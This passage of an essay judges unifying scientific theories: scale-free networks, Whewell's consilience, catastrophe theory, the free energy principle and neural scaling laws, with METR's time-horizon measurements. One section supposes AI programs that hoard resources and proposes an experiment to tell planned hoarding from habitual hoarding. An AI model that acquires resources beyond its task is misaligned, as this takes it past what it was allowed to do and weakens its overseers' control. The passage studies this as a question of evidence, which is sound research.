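Philosophers disagree about what explains the behavior that fluids and magnets share. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that listing the systems' common features isn't enough, and that the explanation comes from showing that their differences don't matter. Marc Lange replied that this view may amount to the one they reject, since being in the same class looks like another common feature. He also objected that a simple model seems to explain a real fluid's behavior while the fluid doesn't explain the model's, even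 though both belong to the same class.

Lange's objections are serious for a theory of explanation, but they make little difference to how much someone should infer from the exponents. Whether they think the real explanation is the symmetry or the irrelevance of everything else, they still can't identify the molecules from the exponent.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made a similar claim about networks. They found that in three real networks, the nodes' degrees (the number of links each node has) followed a power law "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents" (quoted in Holme 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). People call such networks scale-free. Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Yule had used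 the same rich-get-richer mechanism for species.

Their model gives an exponent of 3, but Newman puts the measured exponent for links to websites at about 2.2. A more general version has an extra constant that researchers can adjust to produce any exponent above 2, so it can match the web but would also have matched many other results.

A more basic question was whether the data followed power laws at all. Researchers usually plotted their data on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line, and judged by eye whether the line was straight enough. Log-normal data can look just as straight. Neural scaling laws also appear as straight lines on such axes. Clauset and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which fits a power law to the large values, generates artificial data from that fit, and checks whether the real data stray further from their best fit than the artificial data usually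 do from theirs. It then compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with one, and the other seven, including links to websites, earthquakes and personal wealth, were not. Consistency was often weak support, because a log-normal fitted most of the 17 about as well. The paper found convincing support for a power law in only one case, the frequency of words, and random typing can produce that same pattern.

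New claims kept appearing anyway, "in defiance of systematic reviews", as *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) puts it. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, then tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transportation, social life and information. They graded the evidence in each:

| Result | Share of data sets |
|---|---|
| Strongest evidence for a power law | 4% |
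| At least strong evidence | 10% |
| A power law is at least plausible for the large values | 29% |
| No direct or indirect evidence | 49% |
| A log-normal fits at least as well | 88% |

The rows overlap. No social network reached even the "strong" grade. The choice of networks affected the percentages. 28% of the data sets describe the growth of fungi and slime molds, and none of those were scale-free. Without them, a power law is plausible for 40% of the data sets instead of 29%, but the share with the strongest grade only rises from 4% to 5%.

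Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied to an earlier version of the survey. They thought it unrealistic to expect pure power laws from messy systems, much as friction keeps objects on Earth from following Newton's laws in their simplest form. They allowed the constant C to become a function that changes slowly as the degree grows:

P(k) = ℓ(k) × k^(−γ)

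Here k is the degree, γ is the exponent and ℓ(k) is the slowly changing function. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 had power-law degrees.

The looser definition is mathematically sound, and it fits real data better for good reasons, but it rules out much less than the claim Barabási and Albert made. Voitalov and colleagues explain that no statistical test can establish whether a finite network satisfies the definition, because the function can take almost any shape before it reaches its limiting behavior. Their estimates also depend on a cutoff for the exponent, which they call "completely arbitrary".

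According to Holme, others objected that "scale-free" describes what a network would become if it kept growing forever. A network that fails the test today might pass when it is larger, or the reverse. Holme would keep both ideas but give them different names, one for finite data and one for the infinite limit. But he admits that testing the infinite version means working out how a network grows and projecting that forward, which is impossible if nobody recorded the growth.

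*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) offers a more testable defense. It takes smaller random samples of each network's nodes and checks whether the results change with sample size as they should for a scale-free network. Many networks pass. This is better evidence than a looser definition provides, because a network can fail the test.

Even so, the networks don't form a universality class like that of fluids and magnets. About a third of Broido and Clauset's data sets had exponents of 3 or more and another third had exponents below 2, and no theory had predicted which networks would have which exponents. A perfect power law in every network still wouldn't have established preferential attachment, since other mechanisms also produce power laws. Broido and Clauset call the distribution of degrees a "weak discriminator" between mechanisms. They accept preferential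 attachment for scientific citations, where papers' dates let researchers check whether papers with many citations gain new ones faster.

### Find an observation on which the mechanisms differ

The same approach works for other shared patterns. Before collecting more examples, a defender of a theory should list the mechanisms that could have produced the ones he has, then look for a prediction on which they differ. Word lengths provided such a test for random typing, and the order in which papers gain citations provides one for preferential attachment.

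In the theory about hoarding, a learning program might hoard through planning, by predicting a shortage and preparing for it. Or it might hoard from habit, because training in an unpredictable environment taught it to pick up whatever it sees. Both mechanisms would make programs hoard more where supplies vary, so testing a hundred more such environments wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers could instead give trained programs a signal they have learned to associate with steady supplies. A program that plans should stop hoarding before the supply changes, while one that acts from habit should carry on.

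Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the programs plan and a 70% chance that they act from habit. She expects a planning program to stop early 90% of the time and a habitual one 10% of the time. If the programs stop early, the likelihood ratio is 9 and her probability for planning rises to about 79%. She would then have some reason to expect hoarding from other AI systems that plan and face uncertain supplies, even if their training never rewarded it. If the programs carry on, her probability for planning falls to about 5%, and she should expect hoarding mainly from systems with similar training.

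## Try the checks on grand unifications that failed or remain disputed

In 1840, Whewell claimed that nobody could point to an example, "in the whole history of science, so far as I am aware", of consilience supporting a hypothesis that turned out to be false (quoted in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*). If he was right, a theory that passed his test of consilience would need no further checks.

His two favorite examples were Newton's law of gravitation and the wave theory of light. Both ran into trouble after he died in 1866.

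### What happened to Whewell's own examples

In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, in which a force acts instantly across empty space, with one in which mass bends space and time, and planets follow the bends. Newton's law is, strictly speaking, false, but it is extremely accurate. Mercury travels about 538 million arc-seconds around the sun in a century, and Newton's theory failed to explain a shift in its orbit of about 43 arc-seconds, or less than one part in ten million. Someone who concluded in 1840 that one law covers moons, planets and tides would have been wrong about what gravity is, but could still have used that law to predict a planet's position correctly almost every time.

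A bigger problem for the wave theory was its assumption that light waves, like waves in water, need something to travel through. Physicists supposed that an invisible substance called the ether filled all of space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through it and found none. Physicists gave up the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary.

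In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that succeeded in their day but described things we now think don't exist. His examples include the ether, phlogiston (a substance that burning objects supposedly release) and caloric (a fluid of heat). He argued against scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. Whewell's claim is a strong form of that view.

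Several items on the list never passed anything like Whewell's test. Doctors who blamed illness on an imbalance of four bodily fluids could explain any case after the fact, much as Adler could. The ether is a more serious counterexample, because the wave theory of light did predict one class of facts from another.

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that we should separate the parts of a theory that produced its successes from the parts that sat idle. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel, for example, worked out how much light bounces off glass when it arrives head-on:

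reflected share = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

Here n measures how much the glass slows the light. Ordinary glass has an n of about 1.5, so 4% of the light bounces back. Fresnel believed in the ether, but the modern theory of electric and magnetic fields gives the same formula, which engineers still use.

The ether did contribute to at least one successful prediction, which counts against this reply. Fresnel also assumed that moving water drags some of its ether along, and he calculated that the water should carry light forward at a fraction 1 − 1/n² of the water's own speed, or about 44%. Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water in 1851 and measured roughly that fraction. Relativity gives the same 44%, from its rule for combining speeds. Worrall concludes from cases like these that success supports a theory's mathematical structure, meaning the relations it describes between quantities,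 more than its account of what the world is made of.

I think Worrall's answer is the best one, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a good objection to all such replies, which is that realists pick out the successful parts of a theory after learning which parts survived. Physicists kept James Clerk Maxwell's equations, but in the 1870s he wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets. A fairer rule is one people could have applied at the time, such as crediting only what the calculations in each field used. By that rule, someone in 1860 would have given Fresnel's formulas a great deal of credit and the ether a little. Whewell's claim is false for whole theories but much closer to the truth for their equations.

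### The mathematics of sudden jumps

Catastrophe theory became famous in the 1970s with far fewer successful predictions to support it. The French mathematician René Thom developed it, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named it and applied it to other fields. According to *The Topology of Everyday Life*, a 1979 book review in The Harvard Crimson, its supporters hoped to unite the collapse of a bridge, the crash of a stock market and the fall of the Roman empire under one theory.

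The mathematics is sound. It describes systems that change suddenly although the influences on them change gradually. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, explains that such a system has an internal state, u, and some control variables that change from outside. For each setting of the controls, the state settles at a low point of a function called the potential, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. The best-known example has two controls, a and b, and the potential

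V = u⁴/4 + au²/2 + bu

The bottoms of the valleys and the tops of the hills are where the slope is zero:

u³ + au + b = 0

Suppose a is −3 and b starts at −3. The only solution is u ≈ 2.1. As b rises, u falls gradually until b reaches 2 and u reaches 1. At that point the valley disappears, and the state drops to the only valley left, at u = −2. If b then falls, the state doesn't jump back up until b reaches −2. This delay is called hysteresis. If a is positive, there is always just one valley and the state never jumps. On a graph of a against b, the settings where valleys appear or disappear form a curve with a sharp point called the cusp.

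This example matters because of Thom's theorem. A system with a smooth potential and two controls, however many internal variables it has, almost always takes one of three forms near an equilibrium: no catastrophe, a single edge called a fold, or a cusp. With up to four controls, there are only seven kinds of catastrophe.

However, the theorem applies only near the equilibrium, and only after a smooth change of variables, which can stretch and bend the axes. Tim Poston, in his encyclopedia entry *Catastrophe Theory*, complains that social scientists did not always appreciate either point. A researcher can't use the theorem to work out which measurable quantities correspond to a and b, or how big a jump will be.

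### Dogs, wars and stock markets

*Catastrophe Theory* (Zeeman, 1976), an article in *Scientific American*, begins with a model of an angry dog. The model's two controls are rage, shown by how far the dog opens its mouth, and fear, shown by how far it flattens its ears. The model predicts that an attacking dog that grows more and more afraid will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee. Zeeman used the same model, called the cusp, for fish defending their nests, arguments, self-pity and nations deciding whether to fight. He admitted that the model did not yet explain the dog's behavior.

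In the war model, the controls are threat and cost. When both are high, a nation may attack or surrender, but it can't negotiate or compromise, because those responses lie in the model's inaccessible middle range. The Cuban missile crisis seems to be a counterexample, since the threat and the potential cost were enormous and the two sides made a deal. A defender could reply that one of the controls must have fallen first, and nobody could show that this was wrong without an agreed way to measure them.

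Zeeman's model of the stock market shows in more detail which choices he was free to make. He took the state to be the rate at which prices change, rather than the prices themselves. One control was excess demand for shares. The other was "perhaps more difficult to identify", but might be related to how much stock speculators hold compared with long-term investors. He also rotated the control axes. In his dog model, rage and fear push behaviour in opposite directions, whereas in the market model excess demand moves prices and speculation determines how far apart the two possible states are.

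The cusp allows sudden jumps in both directions, but markets usually crash quickly and recover slowly. Zeeman therefore added feedback in which a falling market discourages speculators. This moves the market back to the region with only one state, so prices can recover smoothly. The feedback is plausible, but the cusp would have fitted without it if markets had jumped up as suddenly as they crash. Since the model could accommodate either result, the slow recovery has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The crashes add little evidence because they were the reason for choosing a cusp.

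The model does make one riskier prediction, that crashes are worse when speculators hold more of the market. In the equation above, the jump is 3 units when a is −3 and 6 units when a is −12. But the theorem lets researchers stretch the axes, so it doesn't imply that four times as much speculation will double the size of a crash. The model therefore predicts only that more speculation means bigger crashes, which someone who had never heard of catastrophe theory might also predict.

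### What the critics got right and wrong

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), they used the war model to argue that the catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They also argued that the models used no deep mathematics and rested on ambiguous or far-fetched hypotheses.

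A study of prison riots was one of the easiest targets for critics of catastrophe theory. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how Zeeman modeled disturbances at Gartree Prison in 1972. He measured alienation by adding punishments to segregation, and tension by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Critics called these variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks they were mostly right. Thom himself later agreed that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded", although he still valued the theory as a way of classifying similar situations.

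The critics made mistakes too. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, cites letters to *Nature* that pointed out errors and misquotations in their article. Rosser adds that Zahler and Sussmann called the stock-market model unscientific because some of its traders chase trends instead of having rational expectations. After the American stock market fell 22% on October 19, 1987, economists became much more willing to include such traders in their models. This supports Zeeman's assumption about traders more than his use of the cusp, because most of the later models don't use catastrophe theory.

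Rosser's broader complaint is that economists rejected the sound applications along with the bad ones. One example he gives is a model of trout in the Great Lakes that helped researchers study how to maximize catches without causing a collapse. He also describes a 2003 paper on lake pollution that uses a cusp from Thom's book without mentioning catastrophe theory. *Cusps and butterflies* (2015) openly applies the theory to marine ecosystems. The mathematics has also continued to develop. *Bistable boundary conditions implying codimension 2 bifurcations* (Rand and Saez, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a particular pattern of two opposing folds around the edge of a range of settings guarantees at least one cusp inside that range.

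Rosser is right that these applications should be judged separately, but they still need a potential. An elastic beam has one, its energy, but the economist Yves Balasko concluded that economic systems rarely do. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope*, a more recent guide for economists, also finds that the theory has limited relevance to their models.

The cusp can be tested more strictly in physics, where it predicts a number. When b is 0 and a is negative, the two stable states are at √(−a) and −√(−a), so the gap between them shrinks with an exponent of 1/2 as a approaches 0. A smooth change of variables doesn't alter that exponent. Beams buckle suddenly, and they match it. Fluids also change suddenly, and Zeeman rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, but the measured exponent for real fluids is about 0.326. Near the critical point,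 fluctuations of every size become important and the assumption of a smooth potential fails.

### Shannon's warning about information theory

Claude Shannon worried about a similar fashion for his own work. He had founded information theory in 1948 to study communication, and its main results are theorems. One of them gives the capacity of a noisy line, the highest rate at which it can carry a message with as few errors as the sender likes. If the line flips each bit (a 0 or a 1) with probability p, then

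capacity = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A line that flips 11% of its bits has a capacity of about 0.5, so the sender needs to transmit at least two bits for each bit of the message.

By 1956 people were applying information theory to fields including biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, warned that the theory had perhaps grown "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but said that applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". For example, he said that experiments, not mathematics, must establish whether people sometimes act like ideal decoders. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

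The psychologist George Miller carried out the kind of check Shannon wanted in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People could remember about nine binary digits, or 9 bits. If short-term memory held a fixed amount of information, they should not have been able to remember even one word chosen at random from a list of a thousand, which carries about 10 bits. They could remember about five such words. Miller concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of meaningful chunks, not bits. This doesn't contradict Shannon's theorems, which apply to memory only if memory meets their assumptions. So proving a theorem in one field is no evidence that its assumptions hold in another.

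### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living things and to physical systems in general. It holds that anything that keeps its form while exchanging influences with its surroundings behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called free energy. In *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* (2010), Friston used it to connect perception, action and learning.

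Despite its name, this free energy comes from statistics:

free energy = −ln P(observation) + D

The first term is the surprise, which is larger for less probable observations. D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of an observation are from those given by Bayes' theorem, and is zero when they match.

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. Its model puts the probability of a nearby cat at 20%, and the probability of a rustle at 90% with a cat and 30% without one. The overall probability of a rustle is then 42%, so the surprise is about 0.87. If the mouse keeps its belief at 20%, D (the divergence of its belief from the correct one) is about 0.12, and the free energy, which is surprise plus D, is about 0.98. If it updates to the correct 43%, D falls to zero and the free energy falls to 0.87. Friston's account treats this updating as perception. The mouse can also act, for instance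 by moving somewhere with fewer unexpected rustles.

An obvious objection to the free energy principle is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that animals have evolved to expect food, movement and variety, so an empty room would surprise them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the principle very flexible. If a theorist can infer what an animal expects from what it does, the principle will fit both an animal that explores and one that hides.

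Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle. In a 2018 interview he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Hamilton's principle doesn't predict a planet's path until someone specifies the energies involved. Similarly, Friston says researchers should test the particular models they build with the free energy principle, such as models in which brain areas send predictions to one another and correct the errors.

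Some of these models do make risky predictions. Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023) grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them with mixtures of two hidden signals. The neurons gradually came to respond to one signal or the other, and a model based on early recordings predicted how the network would change later. This is good evidence for the model but weak evidence for the principle, because Friston could have kept the principle and blamed the model if the prediction had failed.

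Distinguishing the principle from its models therefore answers the charge that the whole research program is untestable, but it also removes most of the support that the principle might have gained from fitting many fields. Critics can still test the mathematical claim about which systems the principle covers. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) examined simple linear systems and found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings. Friston's supporters may be able to weaken those conditions, but they can't assume that the principle applies to everything that persists.

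### How the cases score

The table scores these theories on the four checks, with the atomic theory as a success for comparison.

| Theory | Does one field predict another? | Did it have few chances to fit? | Is the evidence free of a serious shared error? | Does it rule out other mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Newton's gravitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
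| Light as waves in an ether | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Catastrophe theory in social science | No | No | No | No |
| Information theory outside communication | Rarely | Varies | Varies | Rarely |
| Free energy principle | Not by itself | No | Partly | No |

Newton's theory and the ether theory both did well on the first check but badly on the last. The evidence of Whewell's time could not distinguish a gravitational force from curved space, or an ether from fields that need no ether. Physicists later replaced both the force and the ether. Catastrophe theory did badly on the third check because the same few enthusiasts chose the variables and judged the fit in one field after another.

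### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Hindsight may have biased these scores, because most of the outcomes are already known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A physicist in 1860 might well have given the ether a "yes" on the third check, because almost everyone then thought waves needed a medium.

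The choice of cases is also biased. Catastrophe theory, mesosomes and, to a lesser extent, scale-free networks are standard examples because they failed so publicly. Many failed unifications disappeared without anyone writing their history, and successful ones became textbook science that people no longer think of as unifications.

Laudan's list has this problem too. One false theory that passed Whewell's test is enough to refute Whewell, but even a long list can't show that most theories that pass are false. The philosopher Peter Lewis made this point in 2001. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, every true one passes a test, and 5% of the false ones pass by luck. If 20 of the theories are true, 49 false ones also pass, so 71% of those that pass are false. If 200 are true, 40 false ones pass, so only 17% of those that pass are false. In either case, a historian could list 40 false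 theories that passed.

To estimate the real rate, historians would have to choose cases without looking at the outcomes. They could take a particular set of journals and collect every theory from one decade that claimed to unify several fields. People who don't know what happened next could score each theory using only evidence from that time, and the historians could then compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring theories survived. Among the theories in the table, the free energy principle comes closest to allowing such a test, because its outcome is still unknown.

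## Apply the checks to scaling laws

Unlike the free energy principle, neural scaling laws make numerical predictions that an experiment can contradict. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss before it finished training the model, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Loss measures a language model's error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

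People who call scaling laws universal may mean only that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, whatever the data. They may instead mean that the curve is always a power law, or even that the exponent is always the same, as it is for fluids and uniaxial magnets. The evidence is good for the smooth curve, fairly good for the power law and poor for the exponent.

The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

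L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens the network trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these terms shrink. Doubling N cuts A/N^a by 22% if a is 0.35, but by only 5% if a is 0.07. Researchers have to fit all five constants (E, A, B, a and b) to experiments.

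### The results of 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

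Many of the same researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, report these exponents:

| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for the best model size as compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.64 |
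| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.69 |

A power law fitted every row, with an added constant for everything except language. This is informative because the loss could have leveled off early or jumped around. But the exponents for model size differ by a factor of more than three. They differ even among the three image rows, which use the same collection of photographs at different resolutions. Someone who knew the exponent for language could not have worked out the one for video, so under the first check there is no prediction from one kind of data to another.

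The last column looks much more like a shared constant. In every row, the best model size grows roughly as C^0.7, where C is the amount of computing power used for training. Henighan and colleagues called these exponents "nearly universal".

### A constant that changed when another team measured it

The exponent of 0.73 implied that developers should spend extra computing power mostly on bigger models. A developer with 100 times as much computing power would make the model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much data.

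*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reached a different rule after training more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters. It found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with a hundred times the computing power, both should be ten times as large. To test this rule, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The prediction was risky because the older rule favored a model closer to Gopher's size.

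The calculation behind the rule is short. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Minimizing the loss under that limit gives

best N ∝ C^(b/(a + b))

If a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. One was to fit the full formula, which gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and so an exponent of about 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from the published plots and found that this fit matched the data badly and that its margins of error were too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which gives an exponent of 0.51 and agrees with the other two methods.

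With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla. This small difference explains how a wrong rule could go uncorrected for two years. Near the best split between model size and data, trading one for the other barely changes the loss, so the best split is hard to locate.

Text, images, video and mathematics all gave an exponent of about 0.7. For language, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the discrepancy with Chinchilla to two choices by Kaplan and colleagues. Their counts of model size excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, partly because the trends looked cleaner without them, and they worked with small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. Applying the same choices to Chinchilla's formula produces an exponent close to 0.73.

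Each new kind of data helped rule out the possibility that 0.7 was peculiar to text. But as with the mesosome, none could reveal a flaw in the method, because overlapping teams had used much the same method every time. Hoffmann and colleagues studied only language, so the exponents for images and video may still be right, but their agreement with the 0.7 found for text no longer supports them.

The newer rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, and finds that which count is used makes little difference to the recommendation. But the exponent isn't always 0.5 either. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated it on three text datasets and got values from 0.45 to 0.58.

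### How the choice of formula changes the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 and the corrected exponent of 0.35 both describe how transformers improve on text as they grow. Most of the gap may come from the term E, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. If the corrected formula is exactly right and data is unlimited, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.61, and one with a billion has a loss of 2.17. A pure power law through these two points, with no E, has an exponent of 0.08.

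This also spoils the comparison in the table of 2020 results. The formulas in the image rows include a floor, but the one in the language row doesn't, because the researchers could not yet estimate the floor for language. Part of the difference between 0.070 and 0.24 therefore comes from using different formulas.

The two teams also combined model size and data differently. The Chinchilla formula adds their effects. Kaplan and colleagues raised the sum to a power, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula with features of both. When fitted to a full grid of model and data sizes from one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one for 99.8%, and both do about equally well on the most distant runs. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only an L-shaped part of the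 grid, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant runs was about six times as large as the new formula's.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects this problem to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. A good fit within the tested range is therefore weak evidence about which formula will hold far outside it, and forecasts depend on which one does.

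### Three explanations of the curve

Many unrelated mechanisms produce power laws, and theorists have proposed several for neural networks. They disagree about what sets the exponent.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation in 2020. Real data, such as images with thousands of pixels, may vary in only d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this on artificial data whose dimension they could control.

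This explanation connects two separate measurements, since someone could measure the dimension d from the data and use it to predict the exponent. But for language, an exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, while an exponent of 0.35 implies a d of about 11. Until researchers settle the exponent, a defender of the explanation could claim that a wide range of measured dimensions match it.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested instead that networks learn discrete skills, starting with the ones they need most often. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(a + 1), a network with room for n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−a). Smooth improvement would then be the sum of many small jumps. Rare skills also need more data before they appear often enough to learn, which gives the prediction

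b = a/(1 + a)

With a = 0.35, the theory predicts b = 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected value is 0.37. The faulty fit that they corrected was much closer to the theory, with 0.28 against a predicted 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues' measured exponent is also higher than predicted, at 0.095 against 0.071. Michaud and colleagues found that models learned some tokens abruptly and others gradually. The theory can explain the gradual learning by assuming that those tokens depend on several skills, but that assumption makes the theory more flexible.

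The third explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) found that with strong superposition, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width for many distributions of features. A transformer's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to its number of layers times its width squared. If designers increase layers and width in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a should be about 1/3. That is close to the 0.35 for language, but well above the 0.13 to 0.24 that Henighan and colleagues measured for images. A defender could reply that image models have weaker superposition, but researchers would have to look inside the models to check.

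The image results somewhat favor the geometric account, because larger images can vary in more ways and have lower exponents. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) also ties the exponent to a property of the data, its redundancy. A more decisive experiment would change the data's dimension while keeping the frequency of its features fixed. The exponent should then change if the geometric account is right and stay about the same if superposition is strong.

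A 2025 result comes closer to what physicists mean by universality. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics*, Shikai Qiu and colleagues plotted how the loss falls during training for networks of different sizes. When they rescaled each curve to end at the same point, the curves coincided. With a gradually shrinking learning rate, the curves differed less between sizes than between repeated runs of one network. The curves no longer coincided when the researchers scaled the training settings badly, so the test could have failed. But the result relates small and large networks that share a training recipe, and the researchers derive it from ordinary power laws, so it doesn't show which explanation of those power laws is right.

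### From loss to what a model can do

For safety, people want to know what a model with a loss of, say, 1.97 can do, and inferring a model's abilities from its loss is less reliable than using a scaling curve to predict the loss.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises gradually from 70% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 60%. Someone who measured only success on the whole task would see little progress for a long time and then a lot.

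Henighan and colleagues found that when they retrained their image models to classify photographs, larger models kept improving even after their loss on the original task had begun to level off. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training. But they improved only as much as their better performance on the training problems would suggest, so size itself gave no extra ability to generalize.

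Later work on language models is also mixed. Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models and used the smaller ones to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks, with a twentieth of the computing power needed to train the larger model. They had chosen tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at 46 tasks individually and found predictable scaling in only 39% of them. Performance on the rest followed other patterns, such as staying flat, jumping or getting worse. They also found that a seemingly harmless change, such as measuring loss on a different dataset, could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

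Both results can be true, because averaging hides the irregular tasks. An average is good enough for judging whether a bigger model will be more useful overall, but it is much less helpful for judging whether the model will be able to design a pathogen, which is a single task and probably one on which small models score no better than chance.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, avoids this step by measuring abilities directly. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting

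ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h/t)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. With a typical β of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 23% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

METR's original tasks mostly involved software and research, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer visually, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubling at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only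 about every 20 months. None of the domains showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

Doubling times of two months and six months are only loosely similar. A horizon grows 64-fold in a year at the first rate and 4-fold at the second. Physicists, by contrast, argue over differences as small as the one between exponents of 0.324 and 0.341.

METR's choice of benchmarks also favored agreement. METR needed public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if longer tasks were hardly any harder for models, as with questions about videos. That is reasonable, since a time horizon has no clear meaning for such benchmarks, but it removes results that would not have fitted the pattern. METR also warns that people may create benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect fast progress, and that benchmark tasks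 are easier to train on because a computer can readily score them.

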